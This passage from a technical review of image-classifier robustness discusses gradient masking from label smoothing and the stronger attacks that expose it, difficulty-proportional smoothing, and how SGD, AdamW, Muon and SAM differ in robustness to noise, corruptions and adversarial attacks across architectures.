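| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.0 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack | 6.9 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.2 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| PGD computed on an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

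The ODI attack fooled the smoothed network on almost every image, although that network had the highest clean accuracy and looked far more robust than either adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD. The adversarially trained networks lost only a few points between PGD and the strongest attack. The column that Fu and colleagues label "AA" reports only self-adjusting PGD, which is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Running all four could only have lowered the 6.9% further.

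Two other results in the table are signs of gradient masking. A single large step broke more images than 20 small ones, although the longer attack should be stronger. Perturbations computed on a different network also worked much better than PGD with full access to the smoothed network. (TRADES scores higher on those transferred perturbations than on clean images, so that test may have used different images or another copy of the network.)

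Smoothing prevents the extreme confidence that causes the vanishing gradients described earlier, so they don't explain why PGD is weak against the smoothed network. Replacing cross-entropy with the difference between two scores made no real difference, since PGD still left 74.1% accuracy. The starting point mattered much more. In a C&W attack with an ℓ2 limit, the smoothed network kept 37.8% accuracy when the search began at the original image and 8.5% when it began at a black image. The same change lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by less than 2 points. Near the original image, the gradients seem to lead PGD to points where the loss is high for that neighbourhood but the label is still correct. Restarts and larger steps let an attack escape these points.

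Fu and colleagues did not find out why smoothing has this effect, but they still recommend it as a quick defence where a low level of protection is enough. That advice is hard to reconcile with their transfer result, because an attacker who has never seen the smoothed network can break it with adversarial examples made against an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images.

### What this means for the MLP-Mixer

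In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, label smoothing raised Mixer-B/16's adversarial robustness (AR) under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. Their PGD takes 20 steps of 0.075ε, which are even smaller than the 0.1ε steps of the 20-step attack that failed against the smoothed WideResNet. The gain could therefore also come from a weak attack rather than real robustness.

However, Tang and colleagues smoothed much less. Their s of 0.1 on 1,000 classes allows a gap of 9.1 between scores, whereas the smoothed WideResNet's scores were less than 1 apart. Fu and colleagues saw a notable gain under PGD only when their smoothing parameter exceeded 0.3. In addition, their WideResNet is a convolutional network, and a Mixer may respond differently.

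AutoAttack could settle much of the question. If the gain is real, the smoothed Mixer should still score close to 8.3% under AutoAttack at 2/255. If PGD was just getting stuck, the score should fall to nearly zero, like the unsmoothed Mixer's. A useful second test would be to attack the smoothed Mixer with perturbations computed on an unsmoothed one. If its score fell below 8.3%, PGD must have missed effective perturbations. A higher score would prove little, because transferred attacks often fail for reasons other than the target's robustness.

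The benchmark includes both kinds of attack, and its worst-case score, which combines all its attacks, suggests that little of the gain is general. The ordinarily trained Mixer-B/16 scored 0.1% at the middle budgets (2/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks). If that network was trained with the benchmark's usual label smoothing, as its recipe suggests, other attacks broke nearly all the images that had withstood PGD. But the score also covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so we can't tell from it whether the Mixer gained some real robustness to ℓ∞ attacks alone.

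### Smoothing during adversarial training

Label smoothing can also make a network look more robust than it is when the network trains on attacked images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a training method called Mask-AT to demonstrate this in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. For each image, Mask-AT adds large random noise, takes one FGSM step, brings the result back within the budget of 8/255 and trains on it with a smoothed label. When they trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 without smoothing, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% at the noise level they chose. Raising s to 0.75 increased that accuracy to about 75%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

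To test whether that robustness was real, they designed an attack guided by a second network, the surrogate, whose gradients are not masked. The attack pushes the target network's scores away from its scores for the clean image and towards the surrogate's scores for the attacked image. The table gives robust accuracy for WideResNets under 100 steps of PGD and under 50 steps of this guided attack. Feature Scattering, a published defence, also combines single-step attacks with label smoothing.

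| Training | s | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | 0.75 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 39.5 | 1.6 |
| Feature Scattering | 0.5 | 68.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 1.1 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.5 | 46.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the guided attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the two single-step methods. On CIFAR-10, it removed more than half of Mask-AT's and about 40% of Feature Scattering's. It hardly affected standard adversarial training and TRADES, which use multi-step attacks. When Naseer and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 with ten attack steps instead of one, the masking largely disappeared. A network can probably learn to resist a single gradient step by curving the loss surface near each image, and smoothing makes this easier. Curving the surface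 is less effective against multi-step training because later steps can adjust to the curve.

Their explanation is that smoothed labels always give weaker training gradients, but this isn't true of a confident network. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score is its probability minus its target. If the probability is 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01 with a hard label but 0.09 with a target of 0.9. The experiments still show masking, but this explanation doesn't account for it.

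Naseer and colleagues also conclude that heavy smoothing can reduce real robustness in multi-step training. Their example is TRADES on CIFAR-10, where smoothing with s = 0.5 lowered robust accuracy under the guided attack from 52.8% to 51.9%. That was the only fall in six comparisons across two training methods and three datasets. The other five rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points, so smoothing made almost no difference in these results. Naseer and colleagues also cite *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang and colleagues, 2021), which varied the strength of smoothing on convolutional networks and found that a moderate amount improved robustness while too much reduced it.

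### More smoothing for harder images

Smoothing may do little on average because it helps on some training images and harms on others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this on CIFAR-10 in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranking the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network got 0% of the 5,000 hardest images right under attack when they were left out of training, and up to 100% when they were included. The network had memorised these images and learned nothing from the rest of the data that applied to them. It did well under attack on easy images even when it hadn't seen them in training.

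This memorisation seems to contribute to robust overfitting. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Similarly, smoothing improved robustness when Lee and colleagues applied it only to hard images, and reduced it when they applied it only to easy ones.

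Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, keeps the hard images but gives them softer labels:

1. Train adversarially for 90 epochs and record how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
2. Rescale these counts into a difficulty d between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
3. For the remaining 20 epochs, smooth image i with strength s_i = s_max · d_i.

With s_max = 0.5, the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its correct class, an image with d = 0.2 has a target of 0.9, and the easiest image keeps a target of 1. Lee and colleagues compared this with uniform smoothing of about the same average strength. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s trained at 8/255. The table shows their robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adjusts its starting points as it runs.

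| Dataset | Training | No smoothing | Uniform | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 51.8 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.1 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 27.4 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.1 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| SVHN | Standard | 35.2 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 47.5 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| STL-10 | Standard | 33.1 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 33.2 | 34.0 | 36.1 |

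Uniform smoothing raised robust accuracy in four cases and lowered it in four. PGD alone would have shown gains in seven of the eight. Proportional smoothing raised robust accuracy in all eight cases, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point except with TRADES on CIFAR-100, where it rose by 2.5 points. Some of the gains from proportional smoothing are close to the sampling margin, but eight gains out of eight are unlikely to be chance.

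Lee and colleagues tuned s_max for each dataset and training method, then set the uniform strength to roughly match the average strength of the proportional method. This may slightly favour the proportional method, since a separately tuned uniform strength might have done better. Their theorem that smoothing should be proportional to difficulty also gives limited support. The quantity they optimise is linear in each image's target, so the best target would be at one of the two permitted extremes, not at a proportional value between them.

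Masking appeared here too, even though training used ten attack steps. On SVHN with standard adversarial training, proportional smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, a gain of 23.6 points, but the gain under the stronger attack was only 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking and report that they did not see it on the other datasets or with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, they also used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, not gradients. Proportional smoothing raised accuracy under RayS by 1.0 point with standard adversarial training and 1.3 points with TRADES, so at least part of the gain on that dataset is probably real.

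More smoothing helped only up to a point. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 52.4% at s_max = 0.1 to 54.3% at 0.7, then fell to 53.9% at 0.9. Clean accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.2% over the same range. In a longer, 200-epoch run, adding weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 54.0% to 55.9%, so the two techniques don't just duplicate each other. All these networks are convolutional, so whether proportional smoothing also helps transformers or Mixers is still untested.

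## Does the choice of optimiser change robustness?

The choice of optimiser changes robustness, though much less than adversarial training does, and the best choice depends on the architecture. After ordinary training, convolutional networks have usually withstood noise and weak attacks better when trained with SGD than with Adam, but a small vision transformer handled corrupted images better when trained with Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser, gave the best average results on corrupted images in both kinds of network. It is unclear which optimiser is best for adversarial training, because the broadest comparison does not report tuning the learning rate separately for each one.

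### One step with the same gradient

For each layer, training computes a matrix G that holds the gradient of the loss for every weight in the layer's weight matrix W. The optimiser turns G into a change in the weights. SGD with momentum adds up past gradients in a matrix M, fading the old ones by a factor μ (usually 0.9), and moves the weights by the learning rate η times M:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta M_t$$

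AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2$$

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat{M}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{V}_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero, λ is the weight decay, and the tiny constant ϵ, which is unrelated to the attack budget, prevents division by zero. Adam is the same without the weight-decay factor. RMSProp, an older method, also lacks that factor and uses the current gradient instead of its average.

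Muon treats the weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions of M and sets all the strengths to 1:

$$M_t = U_t\Sigma_t V_t^{\top}, \qquad W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta\,U_tV_t^{\top}$$

Suppose a layer has four weights and its gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

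which has singular values 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the first step of each optimiser with η = 0.1 and no weight decay.

| Optimiser | Change in first row | Change in second row | Singular values of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −0.04, −0.01 | −0.07, −0.04 | 0.09 and 0.01 |
| AdamW | −0.10, −0.10 | −0.10, −0.10 | 0.20 and 0 |
| Muon | −0.08, +0.06 | −0.06, −0.08 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

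SGD keeps the proportions of the gradient, so almost the whole step goes in the stronger direction. On its first step, AdamW divides each gradient entry by its absolute value, which leaves only the sign. All four entries are positive, so all four weights fall by the same amount. Muon moves equally far in the stronger and weaker directions. It raises one weight whose gradient entry is positive, but the full step still lowers the loss, by about 0.1 to a first approximation.

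Computing the exact directions would be slow, so Muon approximates them. It scales M down to a matrix X and repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which pushes every singular value towards 1. In this example, the smaller singular value starts at 0.11 and reaches 0.71 after five rounds and 0.999 after eight.

If the gradient were ten times smaller, SGD's step would also be ten times smaller, but the steps of AdamW and Muon would stay the same. A learning rate that works for one optimiser can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

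Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the point at which training computes the gradient. It looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_W \max_{\|E\|\le\rho} L(W+E)$$

Each update in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights instead of the pixels. Each update needs two forward and backward passes.

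### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp in ordinary training on seven image datasets. For each optimiser, they tried a wide range of learning rates and chose the model with the highest accuracy on clean validation images. They trained convolutional networks without weight decay and used no augmentation beyond flips.

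The last three columns of the table show a network's accuracy averaged over random noise, an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack. All figures are averages over three training runs. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

| Dataset | Clean: SGD | Clean: Adam | Clean: RMSProp | Disturbed: SGD | Disturbed: Adam | Disturbed: RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
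| MNIST | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| Caltech101 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 71.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

Networks trained with SGD had the lowest accuracy on clean images on six of the seven datasets, but the highest on disturbed images on all seven. On disturbed images, their lead over the better of Adam and RMSProp ranged from 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points. Noise produced some of the largest differences. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the SGD network had 67.2% accuracy under moderately strong noise, compared with 29.1% for Adam and 28.3% for RMSProp.

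The differences under attack matter only for small budgets. On CIFAR-10, SGD scored 53.9% and Adam 50.6% at 1/255, but at 4/255 they scored 0.9% and 0.2%. Choosing SGD is therefore no substitute for adversarial training. SGD also fell behind in a few of the tests with the weakest disturbances. For example, RMSProp did slightly better under the smallest ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-100 and the mildest noise on Caltech101.

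These networks also had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the activations in each layer. When Ma and colleagues added it, SGD's advantage under noise shrank on some datasets. On CIFAR-100 with medium noise, SGD led Adam by 14.7 points without batch normalisation (46.3% against 31.5%) but by only 1.5 points with it. On Caltech101, where the noise had ten times the variance, RMSProp matched SGD at 45.4%. SGD's advantage under attack was more stable, and on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 it grew from 8 to 12 points.

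Adding momentum to SGD made little difference overall. SGD was also more robust on a set of spoken commands, where it scored 36.7% under a medium ℓ∞ attack and the other two optimisers scored 29.2% and 31.0%. The clean accuracies of all three were within a percentage point of each other.

### Patterns that the training images lack

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies in the images. They removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, starting with the highest frequencies or those with the least energy. Networks trained on what was left were still accurate on the original test images. Many frequencies are therefore irrelevant to the task, so ordinary training puts little constraint on how a network responds to them.

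They then added the same amount of noise to the test images in each of ten frequency bands. Noise in the lowest band lowered accuracy by similar amounts for every optimiser. As the frequency rose, the noise soon stopped affecting the networks trained with SGD but still harmed those trained with Adam and RMSProp. On CIFAR-100, those networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

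A small linear problem suggests how this could happen. Ma and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient, as AdamW did in the worked example. Suppose images have three pixels and no training image contains any of the pattern (1, −2, 1), the highest frequency such an image can have. No gradient can contain this pattern either. A possible gradient is (7, 2, −3), for which

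$$7\times1 + 2\times(-2) + (-3)\times1 = 0$$

Gradient descent therefore never changes how strongly the classifier responds to the pattern. Sign descent replaces the gradient with (1, 1, −1), and the same sum becomes 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the step changes the classifier's response to the pattern. The training loss does not correct this change because the pattern is absent from the training images.

An attacker can add the missing pattern to an image. If a linear model fits the training data perfectly, its expected squared-error loss under the worst ℓ2 attack of size ε is

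$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

so any unnecessary weight increases the damage. In a simulation with three inputs, both methods reached almost zero ordinary loss, but the loss under attack was about 15% higher after sign descent. Adam followed nearly the same path as sign descent for the two frequencies that mattered. Gradient descent didn't find the most robust solution either, because it left the random initial weight on the unused frequency as it was. Starting that weight at zero would have fixed this.

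The effect in the simulation is small, and the proof covers only three inputs. For deep networks, Ma and colleagues bounded how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiplied the bounds together. The product was smallest for SGD on all seven datasets, as their account predicts, but it doesn't track the size of SGD's robustness advantage well. On CIFAR-100 the products were 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, less than 4% apart, although accuracy on disturbed images differed by 10 points. The product can also be smaller just because the network's scores are smaller, and as with label smoothing, smaller scores don't make a network more robust by themselves.

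*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) found a much larger difference in another linear problem. One feature equals the correct label, +1 or −1, and two more are always 1. Each training example also has features that no other example shares, either one or five depending on its class. Adam and similar methods give all these features weights of the same size. SGD finds the solution whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length, which relies mostly on the feature that equals the label.

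With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, an ℓ∞ attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.011 to make the Adam-type classifier misclassify an example it had right, compared with about 0.25 for SGD. The corresponding ℓ2 perturbations are about 0.2 and 1. Adding more examples makes the Adam-type classifier increasingly fragile but hardly affects the SGD classifier. Khoury showed that SGD is more robust in both norms, even though the Adam-type solution keeps its largest weight small while SGD keeps the Euclidean length of its weight vector small.

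This example exaggerates the practical difference, because the Adam-type classifier labels every new example as positive and so fails on clean data too. The networks in Ma and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, had almost equal clean accuracy. Khoury also trained 190 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that methods such as SGD "consistently produce more robust models" than adaptive ones.

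### Transformers, Muon and corrupted inputs

The advantage of SGD doesn't seem to extend to vision transformers. Ma and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, and the version tuned with SGD was slightly more robust under strong noise, with 91.3% accuracy compared with 88.6% for Adam. But they started from a network already trained with Adam and changed only its final classifier, so the features inside the network were the same for all three optimisers.

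In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained whole networks on ImageNet. They used the same architecture, data and number of epochs for every optimiser, and tuned each one's learning rate and schedule with the same search procedure. They then tested the networks on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, using three random seeds.

| Network | Epochs | Highest mean accuracy on ImageNet-C | Second | Third |
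|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | Muon | SGD | Adam |
| ViT-S | 300 | Muon | Adam | SGD |

Muon had the highest mean on both architectures. On ViT-S it was best in all four groups. On ResNet-18 it was best against noise and weather, but slightly behind SGD on blur and on digital distortions such as JPEG compression. SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18 but came last on ViT-S. SGD often trains transformers badly, so that result may reflect a generally weaker network.

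This ranking alone doesn't show that Muon's features are more robust, because a network that classifies clean images better will usually classify corrupted ones better too. Ruan and colleagues also measured the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score for a wrong class, using a small classifier trained on each layer's output. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average gap on corrupted images was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. This order matches the ImageNet-C ranking, but a larger gap could also come from larger scores overall.

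They try to separate the two effects in theory. In a one-layer model where groups of classes share some features, they prove that Muon reaches a larger average gap than Adam at any given training loss. The same holds against gradient descent unless training continues until the loss is extremely small. Comparing the optimisers at equal loss removes the advantage of having trained further. However, the proof assumes tiny steps and no momentum, and it doesn't cover how attacks or corruptions change the input.

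Ruan and colleagues also trained two small language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. They left out SGD because it doesn't train such models effectively. They then added typing errors to the test text by inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing them with those on neighbouring keys. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Muon had lower perplexity than Adam for all four kinds of error at both sizes. Here too, part of Muon's advantage may come from modelling clean text better.

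There is little evidence on natural distribution shifts. In the closest test, Ruan and colleagues froze their image networks and trained a new final classifier for satellite images, food, flowers or cars. Muon matched or beat the other two optimisers on every task with both architectures. This shows that its features are useful for new tasks, but it doesn't test whether a network can classify unusual photographs of its original classes without retraining.

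### Adversarial training with SGD, AdamW and Muon

Adversarial training might make the choice of optimiser matter less. In ordinary training, many different weights fit the data equally well, and the optimiser determines which of them the network ends up with. Khoury proved that for linear regression with an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training has a single best solution for nearly every budget. Any reasonable optimiser finds that solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

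In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SGD, AdamW and Muon on five architectures. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD with ten steps. The table shows the networks trained and tested against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, using each network's checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation set.

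| Network | Clean: SGD | Clean: AdamW | Clean: Muon | Robust: SGD | Robust: AdamW | Robust: Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 78.0 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 | 17.9 | 60.7 | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 | 17.0 | 60.4 | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 |

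SGD was best on the smallest convolutional network and both transformers, and Muon was best on the two WideResNets. AdamW almost failed on the transformers. They reached less than 18% accuracy with it even on clean images, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

Some of these rankings depend on when training stops. At the last epoch, PreActResNet-18 scored 43.7% with Muon and 41.7% with SGD, whereas SGD was ahead at the best checkpoint. On ViT-B, the score dropped from 30.4% to 19.9% with Muon, but only to 26.2% with SGD. Muon therefore doesn't prevent robust overfitting, and on transformers it seems to lead to more of it than SGD does.

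The ranking of optimisers can also change with the attack norm. WideResNet-34-10 was 2.6 points more robust to ℓ∞ attacks with Muon than with SGD, but under ℓ1 attacks, which it had not been trained against, it scored 4.9% with Muon and 8.0% with SGD. Yan and colleagues also trained each network on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and measured the share of images that withstood attacks in all three norms. On WideResNet-34-10, SGD scored 37.7%, AdamW 37.2% and Muon 37.9%, which are differences within the sampling margin.

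On ImageNet they trained only a ResNet-50, on the same mixture of attacks, and tested it on 2,000 images. The model trained with SGD kept 22.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Clean accuracy followed the same order, at 56.0%, 48.4% and 42.4%. The promising results for Muon on WideResNets therefore didn't carry over to a larger dataset, at least with the settings they tried.

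Yan and colleagues probably mislabelled one set of their attack results for WideResNet-34-10. Their AutoAttack results equal their main results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. The main results supposedly come from self-adjusting PGD alone, and adding AutoAttack's other attacks should fool the model on at least a few more images. The ranking of the optimisers still holds under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, where Muon scored 49.4%, SGD 46.5% and AdamW 44.6%.

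In the same study, SAM reached 46.1% under ℓ∞ attacks on WideResNet-34-10, close to Muon's 46.7%. It still had 46.2% at the last epoch, when Muon had fallen to 43.8% and SGD to 37.2%. On ViT-B, SAM's best checkpoint was about 2 to 3 points behind those of Muon and SGD, but it led at the last epoch with 28.5%. In one run SAM took about 12% longer than Muon. Its extra pass adds relatively little time in adversarial training because the ten attack steps already take most of the time.

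Yan and colleagues explain Muon's results by a limit on how large its weights can grow. A Muon step adds at most about η to the largest singular value of a weight matrix, while weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of it. The two balance when the singular value reaches

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{0.0005} = 2000$$

However, the largest singular values Yan and colleagues measured were between about 1 and 55, far below this ceiling, so the ceiling can't explain differences between the networks. AdamW's steps are also bounded, so weight decay gives it a ceiling, though a higher one. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest singular values and the lowest robustness of the three optimisers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is loose and describe it as a guarantee of stability, not of robustness.

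### How much of this is the learning rate?

On PreActResNet-18, AdamW's clean accuracy was 13 points below SGD's, which is a sign of poor training in general. Yan and colleagues list a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a single rate of 0.001 for the transformers. Their appendix does not mention tuning the rate separately for each optimiser. If AdamW used 1.0, its early steps would have changed most weights by about 1, a thousand times as much as at its default of 0.001.

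When AdamW ran into trouble on ViT-L, they lowered the learning rate to 0.00005 and raised the weight decay to 0.02, but clean accuracy stayed at 17%. This doesn't show that AdamW is unsuitable for adversarial training of transformers. Bai and colleagues successfully trained DeiT-S with it on attacked ImageNet images, a much harder task, once they introduced the augmentation gradually.

SGD may have had poor settings as well. Its learning rate of 1.0 is ten times the 0.1 that researchers commonly use for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In the earlier comparison of TRADES with standard adversarial training, even a smaller WideResNet-28-10 was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than any of the three WideResNet-34-10s in the table above. Muon may therefore lead there because it tolerates an unsuitable training recipe better than SGD, which is useful in practice but is not the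 same as producing more robust networks. Conversely, Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon's result on ImageNet was weak because it is sensitive to the learning rate, warm-up period and weight decay.

Ma and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, and both found ResNets more robust with SGD than with Adam, one under noise and the other under common corruptions. Tang and colleagues also found ResNet more robust with SGD than with AdamW, without tuning, but MobileNetV3 was more robust with AdamW, so SGD's advantage may not extend to all convolutional networks. The reversal on ViT-S and Muon's lead on ImageNet-C also come from tuned comparisons, but from only one study. In adversarial training, no one has yet ranked the three optimisers after tuning the learning rate for each. Tuning is most likely to shrink AdamW's large deficits, while the differences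 of 2 to 5 points between SGD and Muon could end up favouring either one.

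## Why does the same technique help one architecture and harm another?

No single explanation covers all the reversals. Transformers and Mixers probably gain so much from extra data and regularisation because their starting recipe was weak. AdamW raises MobileNetV3's accuracy on clean images, and that increase predicts most of the gain on corrupted images. Researchers have tested some explanations by changing the suspected cause and retraining the network, but other explanations rest on correlations or are conjectures.

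| Explanation | What it could account for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Dropout, extra data and adversarial training help ViT more than ResNet on corrupted images | Partly tested by intervention |
| Robustness follows accuracy | AdamW makes MobileNetV3 more robust to corruptions | Correlation |
| Uneven curvature | SGD works on ResNet but fails on ViT and Mixer | Tested by intervention, but only for accuracy |
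| Batch normalisation | Attacked images in training lower ResNet's clean accuracy | Tested by intervention in convolutional networks |
| Smooth activation functions | Adversarial training works less well in networks with ReLU | Tested by intervention, with conflicting results |
| Too little capacity | Lightweight networks gain little from more data or weights | Mostly conjecture |

### Room to improve

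ViT-B/16 overfits easily under the plain training recipe of Tang and colleagues, partly because, unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in preference for combining neighbouring pixels. Any technique that makes the training images harder to memorise should therefore help ViT-B/16 more than ResNet-50.

Four different changes to the plain recipe all raised ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-C:

| Change | Before | After |
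|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| Strong transformer recipe | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| Half adversarial training | 30.0 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training | 29.9 | 50.2 |

The first three techniques have little in common, yet they brought the network to almost the same score, which suggests that they fixed the same weakness. Pre-training raised the network's score further, but it raised ResNet-50's only from 41.4 to 42.7. On ImageNet-A, pre-training raised ViT-B/16's score from 3.8% to 23.1% and ResNet-50's from 2.1% to 8.1%.

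If a weak recipe is the cause, adversarial training should help less with a strong one. Under system noise, half adversarial training cut the standard deviation of ViT-B/16's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.39 points with the plain recipe, but only from 0.41 to 0.38 with the strong one. On ImageNet-P, adversarial training reduced flips in the predicted label from 9.9% to 4.7% of frames with the plain recipe, and from 6.6% to 3.8% with the strong one.

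This is only a partial test, because the recipes also used different attack budgets in training. A cleaner test would use the same budget for every recipe. It would also help to train ResNet-50 with a weaker recipe, for example on a tenth of the images, and check whether dropout then helps it as much as it helped ViT.

Room to improve doesn't explain the results under attack. The strong recipe lowered ViT-B/16's worst-case robustness at small budgets from 22.3% to 18.7%, and dropout slightly lowered adversarial robustness in most networks. Room to improve also can't explain why a technique makes a network worse. A network with no room to improve should perform the same, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by many points.

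### Robustness that follows accuracy

A more accurate network usually does better on disturbed images too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how regular this relationship is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on its original test set with its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the models fell close to a line:

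$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + b$$

Φ⁻¹ is the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% is more than four times as large on the probit scale as a rise from 50% to 59%. The table shows R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

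| Original images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a new test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, equally strong in every direction | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise that varies in the same way as the images | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the model size, regularisation, optimiser settings or training length moved models along the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, but not off it. A technique can therefore raise accuracy on shifted images just by raising clean accuracy.

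A rough version of this line, with a slope of about 1.1, runs through four of the ordinarily trained networks in Tang and colleagues' results: the plain Mixer-B/16, the plain ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 with each of its two recipes. The next table compares the line's predictions for five other networks with their actual scores. It treats the ImageNet-C scores as average accuracies, which they seem to be.

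| Network and training | Clean | ImageNet-C, predicted | ImageNet-C, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, SGD | 69.2 | 33.2 | 30.2 |
| MobileNetV3, AdamW | 73.6 | 38.5 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B/16, plain, half adversarial | 70.0 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Mixer-B/16, plain, half adversarial | 68.3 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| ViT-B/16, strong, half adversarial | 74.7 | 40.0 | 48.5 |

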